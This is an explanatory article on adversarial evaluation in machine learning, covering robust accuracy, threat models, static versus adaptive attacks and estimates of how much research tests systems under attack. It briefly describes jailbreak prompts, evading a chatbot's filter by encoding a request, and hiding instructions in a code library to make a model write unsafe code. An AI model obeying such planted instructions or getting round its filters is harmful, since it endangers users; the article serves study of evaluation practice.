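# Why few machine learning papers report adversarial evaluations

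## Average-case tests, adversarial tests and three kinds of scarcity

An adversarial evaluation measures how a machine learning system performs when a person or program is trying to make it fail. The attacker chooses the inputs, the training data or the course of a conversation, within limits that the evaluators state beforehand. In most machine learning evaluations, researchers instead run the system on a fixed set of examples and report the average score.

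The two methods can produce very different results on the same system. An image classifier that correctly names nearly every photograph in a test set may get most of them wrong after an attacker makes changes to the pixels that are too small for a person to notice. Researchers showed this for neural networks in 2013, and spammers were getting around automatic filters well before that. The field of adversarial machine learning now studies such attacks and the defences against them. It is still hard to say whether published AI research contains enough adversarial evaluation, because the complaint that there is too little can mean several things.

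### The average and the worst case

In a typical paper on a new classifier, researchers train the model on some of their labelled examples and test it on the rest. Mądry and Kolter's conference tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, describes the usual measure of performance as the fraction of mistakes during testing.

In symbols, let x be an input, y the right answer, f the model and L the loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake (in the simplest version, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). E stands for the average over the whole population from which the data come. The quantity that the authors want is then the expected loss:

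E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Nobody can compute a model's average performance over a whole population, but its average over a held-out test set is a good estimate. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is not systematically too high or too low. It also becomes more precise with more data. With 1,000 test inputs and an accuracy of 95%, sampling error is only about 1.4 percentage points either way. This holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the test set, and an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that don't.

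Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker into the formula. Write δ for a change to the input and S for the set of changes that the attacker may make. The expected loss under attack is

E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

To compute this, an evaluator draws an input, and the attacker tries every allowed change to it and keeps the one that gives the highest loss. The evaluator repeats this for other inputs and averages the worst-case losses. The attacker is normally allowed to leave an input unchanged, so the loss under attack can't be smaller than the ordinary loss.

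The set S has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, researchers commonly let the attacker shift each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. A photograph of a cat still plainly shows a cat after that change, so a model that labels it "truck" has made a mistake.

A test can use hard inputs without being adversarial. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, also scores models on images with common corruptions such as noise. It averages over the kinds and severities of corruption instead of picking the one that hurts a given model on a given image. Random testing of this sort can miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system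 that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but an attacker who looks for it may find it quickly.

### The terms of an adversarial test

Every adversarial test needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For a malware detector, the threat model might say that the attacker wants a malicious program to pass as harmless, knows which detector is in use, and may rewrite the file in any way that leaves it able to do its damage. Getting a harmless program flagged as malicious would not count as a success. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, a claim that an image classifier is robust is trivial to refute if the attacker may change a picture without limit, because he can replace a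 cat with a dog.

It is not always easy to tell an attack from ordinary behavior. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a workshop report by Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), gives the example of someone who wears sunglasses and so becomes harder for a face recognition system to identify. That person may be trying to evade the system or may just be wearing sunglasses because it is sunny.

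Adversarial tests differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box test the attacker can see the model's internals. For example, a researcher might download an open model and use its parameters to calculate which pixel changes will raise the loss fastest. In a black-box test the attacker sees only outputs, like someone who types into a chatbot's public website and reads the replies. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds a "gray-box" range in between, which includes attackers who know the architecture but not the parameters. It describes black-box attacks as the most practical and gives worst-case testing as the main reason for white-box analysis.

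Measured accuracy depends on how much access the attacker has to the model. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against black-box ones. A model that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand a black-box attacker under the same limits, but not necessarily the reverse.

Tests also differ in whether the attacker responds to the defence. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks made earlier, without regard to the defence. For example, a tester might run a published list of jailbreak prompts (wordings that get a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse) against a new chatbot. Such a test is quick to run and easy to repeat. An adaptive attack is designed, or redesigned, with knowledge of the particular defence. Suppose the new chatbot has a filter that scans prompts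 for dangerous words. The filter blocks the prompts on the old list, so the static test makes it look excellent, but an adaptive attacker finds out how the filter works and writes the request in an encoding that it does not scan. Carlini and colleagues argue that anyone proposing a defence should always try adaptive attacks, because existing attacks were developed against existing defences and may well fail against a new one.

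AutoAttack, the standard test behind RobustBench, falls between these two. It runs four attack procedures in a fixed order and computes new changes to the inputs for each model, but nobody redesigns the procedures to suit the defence. Because of this limit, Croce and colleagues exclude several types of defence for which no standard test is reliable, such as classifiers that behave randomly, and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks on the rest. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind.

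Red teaming is a search for failures without a fixed list of attacks. A company might pay ten people to spend a week trying to get its customer service assistant to reveal other customers' orders, using any method they can think of. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use the term more broadly to include jailbreaking and adversarial testing generally. They also note that red teaming traditionally produced descriptions of weaknesses and now increasingly produces percentages. The narrower sense is worth keeping because a search that finds three alarming failures has succeeded even if nobody knows how often such failures occur.

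### One model, two attacks

Two percentages are the most common measures in the literature. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still handles correctly after the attacker's best attempt. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal.

If a model handles 950 of 1,000 test inputs correctly and a strong attack breaks 700 of those 950, the model's robust accuracy is 25% (250 of 1,000) and the attack success rate is 73.7% (700 of 950). If a weak attack breaks only 50 of the 950, the same model's robust accuracy is 90%.

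| Test | Correct answers out of 1,000 | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 950 | 95% | – |
| Weak attack | 900 | 90% | 5.3% |
| Strong attack | 250 | 25% | 73.7% |

The model is the same in all three rows. An author who ran only the weak attack would report that it is 90% robust, and every number in the paper would be calculated correctly.

What has gone wrong is that robust accuracy, properly defined, covers all the changes in S, while any actual attack tries only some of them. Inputs that the attack failed to break may still be breakable. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and how close it comes depends on the attack. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is in general intractable: exact methods exist, but they do not scale to large models. (Mathematical proofs can supply a bound from below for some models,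 but it often lies far beneath the real value.)

The 25% is also an upper bound. Suppose the strong attack missed 20 of the 50 inputs that the weak attack broke. Together the two attacks break 720 inputs, and robust accuracy falls to 23%. This is why Carlini and colleagues want authors to take the worst result for each input across all attacks. Averaging the 90% and the 25% would give 57.5%, which doesn't correspond to any attacker. The RobustBench leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained for each model. For the top CIFAR-10 entry in an early version, AutoAttack, the standard test, gave 66.58% and the developers' own, slightly different combination of attacks gave 66.56%, so the standard test had missed little in that case.

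In ordinary testing, more data brings the estimate closer to the truth, but accuracy measured with a weak attack will stay at something like 90% even on ten million inputs. Uesato and colleagues describe the reported loss under attack as biased downwards, and the bias can be very large. One defence they re-tested, a filter that removes suspicious noise from images before classification, was 75% accurate under the kind of attack its developers had used and 0% accurate under a stronger one.

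Attack success rates are also ambiguous because the denominator can vary. Some authors include inputs that the model got wrong before the attack, which gives the strong attack a success rate of 75%, or 750 inputs out of 1,000. With chatbots the gap can be much wider. If an attacker makes ten attempts at one forbidden request and one of them works, the rate is 10% per attempt and 100% per request. Chouldechova and colleagues find that the meaning of the term varies between studies and even within a single study. Another language model often judges whether each attempt succeeded, and it can be wrong.

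A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. If an attack stays within the threat model and reaches its goal, the model has a weakness, whatever later experiments find. A failed attack has at least two possible explanations. The model may be robust, or the attack may be poor, for instance because the defence hides the gradients that the attack follows (gradient masking). Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because it means that no attack within the threat model works, and nobody can try every attack.

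A failed attack is some evidence that a defence works, but how much depends on who ran the attack and how. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the evaluation would have detected harmful inputs if the model had any. A team has fairly good reason to think so if it has redesigned its attack several times around the defence and shown that the same attack breaks a similar model without the defence, but almost none if it ran somebody else's code on its default settings. This is awkward for authors who test their own defences, because the less effort they put into the attack, the better the defence looks.

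### What "scarce" can mean

Calling adversarial evaluation scarce can mean that the research specialty is small, that researchers outside it rarely run adversarial tests, or that few published tests are rigorous. Each claim needs different evidence.

The size of the specialty is the number of papers mainly about attacks and defences, such as a new way to fool speech recognisers or a training method that makes them harder to fool. Titles and abstracts are largely enough to estimate it. But the existence of many such papers would not show that researchers outside the specialty run adversarial tests.

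Adversarial tests may also be scarce in papers whose main subject is not robustness. A paper on a new classifier for skin lesions, for example, reports its accuracy and perhaps its speed, but may not test it under attack. Measuring how common such tests are requires a prevalence study, in which somebody defines a sample of papers, reads them and counts how many include an adversarial test. The choice of sample matters, because the absence of a test is not always a fault. Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for testing robustness: real attackers may turn up, the worst case may matter even without attackers, and the gap between machines and people under attack is a measure of progress. None of these reasons may apply to a paper about the memory consumption of a training algorithm. A low share among all machine learning papers is thus much weaker grounds for complaint than a low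 share among papers whose claims an attacker could overturn.

The quality of published tests is the hardest of these to judge from the papers alone. A survey that counts every paper with an adversarial test will include one that reports 90% robust accuracy against the weak attack above. Finding out whether that figure is meaningful usually requires a second team to attack the model again, or at least a close reading of what the first team tried. Vassilev and colleagues argue that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it, and they attribute the weakness of many published evaluations to how difficult and slow that work is.

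One of these counts can improve without the others. If reviewers demanded an adversarial test in every paper on a new classifier, many authors would presumably run a static test in an afternoon and add a row to a table. The share of papers with an adversarial test would rise steeply, but the number of strong tests might not increase.

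## How many papers are about attacks and defences

The size of the specialty is the easiest of the three kinds of scarcity to measure. Several groups have counted papers about attacks and defences, either directly or by breaking down a count of AI safety papers. Their estimates range from about 0.3% of AI research to 25% of the papers at one large conference. The highest figures are probably artefacts, and the others differ largely because the groups counted different things.

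### The origin of "less than 1 percent"

The claim that adversarial machine learning makes up less than 1 percent of AI research goes back to a broader study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022). Toner and Acharya worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University. They used CSET's map of the scientific literature, which puts papers with strong citation links in the same cluster, whatever words the papers use.

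Toner and Acharya looked for safety research in three areas: robustness (why normally reliable systems fail under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (what goes on inside a model) and reward learning (how a model can learn its goal from people). They drew up keywords for each area, such as "adversarial example", and picked 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and cut the list to 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from these and dropped every cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

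Eight safety clusters remained, with 15,197 papers in total. In nearly 2,000 clusters, more than half of the papers were about AI, and those clusters held over 1.9 million papers. The papers in the safety clusters equal 0.8% of that number, and Toner and Acharya concluded that safety research "may make up less than 1 percent" of AI research.

A year later, Musser and colleagues applied the figure to a narrower subject, adversarial machine learning. Reporting on a workshop that CSET held with Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, they write that the field is growing fast but "by some counts" makes up less than 1 percent of academic AI research, citing Toner and Acharya. In an endnote they concede that AI safety is broader than AI security, and that the earlier analysis may have missed some security topics related to confidentiality, which would include attacks that extract private training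 data.

The step works only if the eight clusters contain nearly all the papers on adversarial machine learning, even though a part of safety research can't be larger than the whole. Toner and Acharya never claimed that the clusters did, and they thought it likely that plenty of relevant papers were in other clusters.

Their data allow a more direct estimate. Three of the eight clusters concern robustness. The largest, with 4,406 papers, is almost entirely about creating adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) and defending against them. The second, with 967 papers, mixes adversarial examples with attacks on training data and some work on AI for cybersecurity. The third, with 781, is mainly about testing and verifying systems. The three clusters total 6,154 papers, about 0.3% of the 1.9 million. Removing the papers that Toner and Acharya estimated to be irrelevant leaves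 roughly 5,600, still about 0.3%.

This figure is best treated as a minimum. The real share would reach 1% only if there were 19,000 such papers and the three clusters had missed about 70% of them. That would be a lot to miss, so "less than 1 percent" was probably true of the literature up to 2021, when Toner and Acharya took their data. But it was an average over many years. The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014 and grew quickly only from about 2017, while other clusters in the map include papers from 2000, so the share among papers published in 2020, for example, must have been higher.

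### ETO's larger numbers

CSET also runs the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes statistics on research by subject. ETO's summary *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, reported about 30,000 from 2017 to 2022, also 2% of the total.

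Those two periods overlap for five of their six years, yet the total rose by half and the share of articles with American authors fell from 40% to 30%. A surge of papers in 2023 explains part of the rise, but changes this large suggest that the underlying data changed too.

The 2% is higher than Toner and Acharya's 0.8% at least partly because the category is wider. ETO includes research on adversarial inputs, explainability, unwanted bias, noisy data and the training of people who use AI systems. CSET staff first labelled a set of articles by hand. ETO's developers then wrote simple labelling rules, based on keywords and on clues such as the year of publication, and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they marked an article as safety research. They used these rules to label a much larger set of articles and trained a classifier on those labels. ETO warns that the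 classifier sometimes produces false positives and asks readers to treat its totals as estimates.

ETO's page on adversarial machine learning attributes 8,984 articles from 2019 to 2024 to authors at Chinese organizations, 27% of the world total. That implies about 33,000 articles worldwide, or around 5,500 a year. The American figure (6,064 articles, 18%) and the Indian one (3,848 articles, 12%) imply roughly the same total.

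ETO's safety figures imply roughly 2.25 million AI articles over six years, of which 33,000 would be about 1.5%. This estimate is rough because the two periods are a year apart and "2%" could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5% before rounding. It is still about five times the share in Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters.

The topics of the 33,000 articles are less clear. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) describes how CSET labels its papers. It lists trained classifiers for eight topics, including AI safety and cybersecurity but not adversarial machine learning. For about 1,100 other fields, many of them narrow, CSET uses a method that takes fewer resources. It converts the text of a field's Wikipedia article and the sources cited there into a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It does the same with each paper's title and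 abstract, and scores the paper by how close the two lists are. The three closest fields at each level of a hierarchy become the paper's "top fields".

The adversarial machine learning label probably comes from this second method. ETO's *Documentation* explains that in most cases an article counts towards a subject if the subject is among its three highest-scoring ones, and describes this as a liberal standard that tends to raise totals. An article can therefore count towards a subject that doesn't fit it well. For example, generative adversarial networks are pairs of neural networks that compete during training so that one learns to produce realistic pictures. A paper on them might well be counted, even though it isn't about attacks, because its abstract shares a good deal of vocabulary with research that is.

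Another reason for caution is that ETO credits China with more articles on adversarial machine learning (8,984) than on safety (6,772) for 2019 to 2024. At least 2,212 of the adversarial articles must therefore fall outside the safety category, even though ETO's definition of safety research covers adversarial inputs. Some may be papers of the kind just described. Others may be genuine work on defences that the safety classifier missed, because ETO considers an article less likely to be safety research if it relies on benchmark gains to show its value. A paper that presents a new defence and reports higher robust accuracy than rival defences could easily fit that description.

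### Papers accepted at three conferences

ETO's corpus includes journal articles, conference papers and preprints of any quality. A narrower count, published in 2026, covers the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards. These are the leading general conferences in machine learning, where researchers publish full, peer-reviewed papers much as other scientists do in journals.

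DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, sorted all the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The AI safety class, labelled "frontier & misalignment", covered problems with the most advanced models and with systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The other classes were truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, into the safety class.

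| Conference year | Share in the safety class | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains. It put 298 papers under adversarial robustness and 286 under red teaming, together 1.0% of all accepted papers. Another 199 went under "safeguards", which presumably includes many defences, and adding them brings the share to 1.4%. Since each paper has only one subdomain, a paper that uses attacks to study a model's internals may well be under interpretability, the largest subdomain with 657 papers.

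The 2019 row looks implausibly low for the field's main conferences. It shows the three conferences accepting nine safety papers that year, so at most nine on adversarial robustness. But Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters were growing quickly by then. By ETO's count, American organizations alone published about 1,000 articles a year on adversarial machine learning between 2019 and 2024, and slightly more in 2019 than in 2024.

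The wording of the classes probably explains this. A paper about pixel changes that fool an image classifier has little to do with frontier models or misalignment, and "reliability" describes it quite well. The language model probably put most of the classic work on adversarial examples in the second class, and may have put some in general capabilities. If so, the 1.0% covers only the papers on attacks and defences that the model connected with frontier AI, and leaves out much of the older work.

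The rise from 0.3% to 8.3% therefore doesn't measure how much research on attacks and defences grew. Part of the rise surely reflects the arrival of chatbots, which brought new topics such as jailbreaks into the safety class. ETO's figures for adversarial machine learning are much more uneven. Between 2019 and 2024, annual output fell by 9% in the United States and 13% in Germany, doubled in China and grew almost fivefold in India.

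### An estimate of 25%

An online tracker of conference topics for 2019 to 2025, which appears to tag papers by keyword, gives far higher figures. It labels 11.1% of ICLR papers, 15.0% of ICML papers and 25.0% of NeurIPS papers "adversarial robustness". The figures for AAAI, a general AI conference, and for the computer vision conferences CVPR and WACV are between 20% and 25%.

Overly broad keywords would explain some of this. "Adversarial" is also part of the name of generative adversarial networks, and authors call almost any method that tolerates noise "robust".

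The data also look incomplete. The tracker shows 0.0% for every topic at ICCV, another vision conference. It shows no NeurIPS papers on image generation or multimodal learning (models that combine, for example, text and pictures), which can't be right for a conference that accepts thousands of papers a year. The nonzero NeurIPS percentages are 1.5, 2.9, 4.4 and 25.0, exactly what one, two, three and 17 papers out of 68 would give. If the column is based on 68 papers, the 25% figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, even if those papers were a random sample.

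### Why the answers differ so much

The table compares the estimates. The shares for Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters and for ETO's adversarial machine learning articles were calculated by dividing the published counts.

| Count | Papers covered | Method | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | 1.9 million in AI clusters, to 2021 | Citation clusters | Robustness | 0.3% |
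| Toner and Acharya | Same | Same | Three areas of safety | 0.8% |
| 2026 conference count | 55,794 at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Language model reads abstracts | Robustness and red teaming, within frontier safety | 1.0% |
| ETO | English-language articles, 2019–2024 | Probably closeness to Wikipedia text | Adversarial machine learning | about 1.5% |
| ETO | English-language articles, 2018–2023 | Trained classifier | Broad AI safety | about 2% |
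| Online topic tracker | Six conferences, 2019–2025, apparently incomplete | Apparently keywords | Adversarial robustness | 11–25% |

Each method produces different errors. Keyword searches catch papers that use the right word in another sense and miss papers that use a different word. Aiken and colleagues add that keyword lists can become outdated. Toner and Acharya's list, for example, includes "adversarial example" but neither "jailbreak" nor "red teaming", which are now common terms among researchers who attack chatbots.

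Citation clusters avoid the problem of vocabulary, but each cluster has to be counted or excluded as a whole. Toner and Acharya estimated that 4% of the papers in their largest robustness cluster were irrelevant, and about 20% in each of the other two. The count can also miss relevant papers. For example, a paper on attacks against speech recognition may cite mostly speech research and so fall in a speech cluster that nobody counts.

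A trained classifier can judge papers one at a time, but it reproduces the definition and the mistakes in its training labels. A language model can follow a written rubric without such training. Its judgments then depend heavily on the rubric, as the nine papers of 2019 show, and a model that reads only the abstract will miss an attack that appears only later in the paper.

The denominators also differ. Toner and Acharya divided by every paper in the AI clusters, including old ones and some that are not about AI. The conference count leaves out rejected papers, workshop papers and preprints that never reached one of the three conferences, so it may not represent the research that people do.

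Leaving the tracker aside, a reasonable estimate is that around 1% of AI research papers are mainly about attacks and defences, though the share could be half that or nearly double. The claim of "less than 1 percent" may still be true, but the later counts don't establish it. Because the field is very large, even a small share is a lot of papers, and more than 3,500 a year would remain even if a third of ETO's 33,000 articles did not belong there.

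### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Some of these errors can be corrected with arithmetic, provided that somebody has measured how often the classifier is wrong. Two numbers are necessary. Sensitivity is the share of real safety papers that the classifier finds, and specificity is the share of all other papers that it rightly leaves out. The observed share is the sum of the real papers it finds and the false alarms:

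observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The conference count gave a share of 4.2%. If the language model had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% (rates invented for illustration), the true share would be (0.042 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.022 / 0.88, or 2.5%. In a collection of 10,000 papers, 250 would be about safety, and the model would correctly flag 225 of them. It would also wrongly flag 2% of the other 9,750, which is 195 papers. Nearly half of the 420 flagged papers would therefore not be about safety.

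When a category is rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity, because there are many papers outside the category that could be wrongly counted in it. If sensitivity in the example drops from 90% to 80%, the corrected share rises only from 2.5% to 2.8%. If specificity instead rises from 98% to 99%, the corrected share rises from 2.5% to 3.6%.

Real error rates can be substantial, as Aiken and colleagues found when they checked their cybersecurity classifier against papers that people had labelled. The classifier found 75% of the relevant papers, and 80% of the papers it flagged were relevant. Corrected for both kinds of error, its total of 507,828 papers becomes about 542,000 (507,828 × 0.80 ÷ 0.75). The total is off by only about 7% because the errors nearly cancel, even though one in five of the flagged papers isn't relevant.

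The 2019 figures limit the possible rate of false alarms in the conference count. With a specificity of 98%, the language model would have wrongly flagged about 54 of that year's 2,701 papers, but it flagged only nine in total, so its specificity that year must have been at least 99.6%. If it was equally accurate in later years, correcting for false alarms hardly changes the 4.2%. It may have been less accurate, since many recent papers about language models mention safety in passing and are harder to sort.

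The formula corrects only for cases where the classifier departs from the rubric. If the rubric puts papers on classic adversarial examples under reliability, even a classifier that follows it perfectly will leave them out of the safety total. Counting them would require sorting the 55,794 papers again with a class for attacks and defences of every kind.

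## How often papers on other subjects report an adversarial test

Around 1% of AI papers are mainly about attacks and defences. Only a prevalence study could show how often researchers attack their own systems in the other 99%. The closest reviews recorded other things, such as which metrics authors used or which qualities they praised in their own work, and none counted adversarial tests across machine learning using full texts. These reviews narrow the range a little, but the share is still unknown.

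### Metrics and test data in 195 papers

Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, examined 200 papers from three conferences. They took 100 from ACL, the main conference on language processing (20 per year from 2017 to 2021), 75 from CVPR, a computer vision conference (25 per year from 2019 to 2021), and 25 from the 2021 meeting of MICCAI, a medical imaging conference. All but five of the papers evaluated a machine learning model.

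For those 195 papers, the team recorded which metrics the authors reported, whether the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, and whether the authors reported statistical significance or error bars.

| | ACL (97 papers) | CVPR (73) | MICCAI (25) | All (195) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data from the training distribution | 78 | 72 | 25 | 175 |
| Test data from elsewhere | 28 | 21 | 4 | 53 |
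| Statistical significance | 24 | 0 | 7 | 31 |
| Error bars | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 |

The first two rows overlap because at least 33 papers used both kinds of test data. Accuracy or error rate appeared in 76 papers, and 74 reported F-scores, which combine false alarms and misses, or the closely related measures of overlap between predicted and actual regions.

Adversarial testing was not one of the categories, and the list of metrics could not have shown which papers did it, because a metric describes only how a model's outputs were scored. A paper that reported 95% accuracy on ordinary images and 25% under attack would have counted under "accuracy", just like a paper that reported only the 95%.

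The row on test data from elsewhere is more informative. An input that an attacker has altered no longer comes from the training distribution. If the team counted such inputs in this row, at most 53 of the 195 papers (27%) included an adversarial test. The real number is probably much lower, because the examples that Hutchinson and colleagues give for this row don't involve attackers. In one, the authors trained a model on texts about earthquakes and tested it on texts about floods. In another, they compared a model's output with a dictionary compiled by hand.

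The true share could even be higher than 27%, because the appendix defines five types of test data and none of them is for inputs altered to cause a failure. An attack on an image classifier usually starts from the standard test images, so a reader could reasonably have put it in the first row.

In the rows on statistics, only 31 papers (16%) reported statistical significance, although testing for it takes far less work than designing an attack. Authors who skip that test are unlikely to design an attack unprompted. This evidence is weaker and only suggestive, since reviewers might care about one check and not the other.

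Hutchinson and colleagues also list six assumptions that lead from the question "will this model work well where people use it?" to a single accuracy figure. Two of them bear directly on adversarial tests. The first, which they call "input myopia", is to ignore the input once the model has made its prediction and compare only the prediction with the right answer. An evaluator who does this never checks whether the model gives the same answer to a nearly identical input, and many attacks on image classifiers succeed by making such small changes. The second, which an attacker can make false, is that accuracy on the test data is a good estimate of accuracy in use.

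The sample ends in 2021, before chatbots became a mass product. A sample of ACL papers from 2026 would contain many more studies of systems the public can talk to. Jailbreak tests on these systems are much easier to run than attacks on the translation and parsing models of 2017 were. The share may well have risen since 2021, but these data can't confirm it.

### Values in highly cited papers

Another approach is to look at what authors say in favour of their work. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and marked every property presented as desirable. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

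Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96% of the papers, followed by generalization (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). Robustness and security are also among the 59 values, but not in the top six.

A paper's stated values are a poor guide to whether it reports an adversarial test. The annotators did not read the experiments, where such a test would normally appear, and their robustness label covers much more than attacks. They gave it to a sentence about training on data with wrong labels, and to one that called a finding "robust across different architectures", meaning that it held for several kinds of network.

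The sample is also unsuitable for this purpose because any share for robustness calculated from it combines papers about adversarial robustness with papers on other subjects. The team deliberately picked influential papers, and some of the most influential papers of 2018 and 2019 were about adversarial robustness. One annotated sentence, for example, recommends randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input.

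An appendix to the same study contains the nearest thing to a field-wide count from full texts. Birhane and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each of the more common values, including robustness and security, to label sentences by the words in them. They ran these classifiers on every NeurIPS and ICML paper from 2008 to 2020. On 300 held-out sentences, most of the classifiers had an F1 score of about 0.5 or less. A classifier scores 0.5 if it misses half of the relevant sentences and half of those it flags are irrelevant. Only a few scored above 0.75, mainly those for performance, because authors express that value with a handful of words such as "accuracy". Birhane and colleagues advise readers to be highly sceptical of the results.

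Their counting method makes the errors worse, because a paper counted as expressing a value if the classifier flagged at least one of its sentences. If a classifier wrongly flags one sentence in 200, a paper with 200 sentences, none of them relevant, has a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), so most such papers would be counted by mistake.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) used better classifiers and covered far more papers, with 226,600 abstracts from 86 conferences and journals published between 2013 and 2022. Its word lists reached F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.88. But it sorted sentences into only ten values, none of which isolates robustness or security. *Research Borderlands* (2025), a study of writing in different research communities that reuses the ten values,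 gives "robustness" as another name for generalizability and puts security in a category with fairness, bias, privacy and ethics. A sentence about resisting an attacker could therefore be classed with one about a translation model that also works on legal texts. Even finer categories could miss some adversarial tests, since an abstract may leave out an attack that the paper reports.

### Reviews of single fields

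Reviews of a single field can define an attack more exactly, but many include only papers that have the property being counted. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed methods for getting language models to write secure code, searching the literature from 2021 to June 2026. They included only studies that evaluated the code for security, and excluded those that tested only whether it worked. Every paper in their review therefore has a security evaluation, so the review can't show how common such evaluations are in code generation research as a whole. Measuring that would require a sample of all papers on the subject, most of which may never mention security.

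The review is more useful for showing how much depends on the rule used to classify papers. Some researchers scan generated code for known patterns of weakness, while others run the program and try to break into it. Patir and colleagues warn that code can pass a scan and still contain a flaw that a real exploit would reveal. They add that researchers who improve security through the prompt, for instance by adding reminders or examples of safe code, usually rely on scanners and similar fixed checks.

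Suppose a language model writes a login page, and a tester types a database command into the password field to see whether the page will execute it. The tester has attacked the page but not the model, which received an ordinary request. To attack the model, someone might hide instructions in a shared code library so that the model writes an unsafe page after reading them. A reviewer who counts every security evaluation will report a much higher share of papers with adversarial tests than one who counts only attacks on the model. The login test should probably count as an adversarial test of the code, since the tester chose an input to make the code fail, but a scan of the code should not.

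Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) do give shares in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, but for the literature on AI auditing. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that went beyond the model to cover how a system's parts work with each other and with their surroundings. They then recorded which qualities each document claimed to assess.

| Quality | Share of the 58 documents |
|---|---|
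| Technical performance | 69.0% |
| Transparency | 56.9% |
| Robustness | 48.3% |
| Safety | 22.4% |
| Security | 20.7% |

This does not mean that half of audits include an adversarial test. About two-thirds of the documents (65.5%) propose an approach to auditing instead of applying an existing one, so some of their authors may not have tested anything. Davis and colleagues recorded what the documents claimed to assess and did not judge whether the audits achieved it, though they do note that in one audit of skin cancer classifiers, the authors claim to assess whole systems but measure only the model. An assessment of robustness may also only test blurred pictures, and one of security may only check who has the password.

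Only 12 of 58 documents about audits list security as something to assess, even though people who write about audits are more interested in what can go wrong than the average author of a machine learning paper. The share among ordinary machine learning papers is presumably lower, but the two samples are too different to compare properly.

Developers of large language models also publish adversarial tests in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. The tests commonly include red teaming and jailbreak prompts. System cards are not peer-reviewed, and the developer decides what to test and what to publish. They also cover a small number of widely used models, while the conferences accept thousands of papers on methods that may never be used in practice. Adversarial tests could therefore be routine in system cards and still be rare in papers.

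None of these reviews gives the share of papers that report an adversarial test in fields where the opponent is obvious, such as malware and intrusion detection, detectors of AI-generated images, and AI agents that act on what they read on the web. Those shares would be the most informative. The reviews give only partial information about medicine. All 25 of the MICCAI papers tested on data from the training distribution, and four also used other data. Healthcare was the most common application in the audit literature, at 34.5% of documents, but Davis and colleagues do not say how many of those audits included an attack.

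### Which papers need an adversarial test

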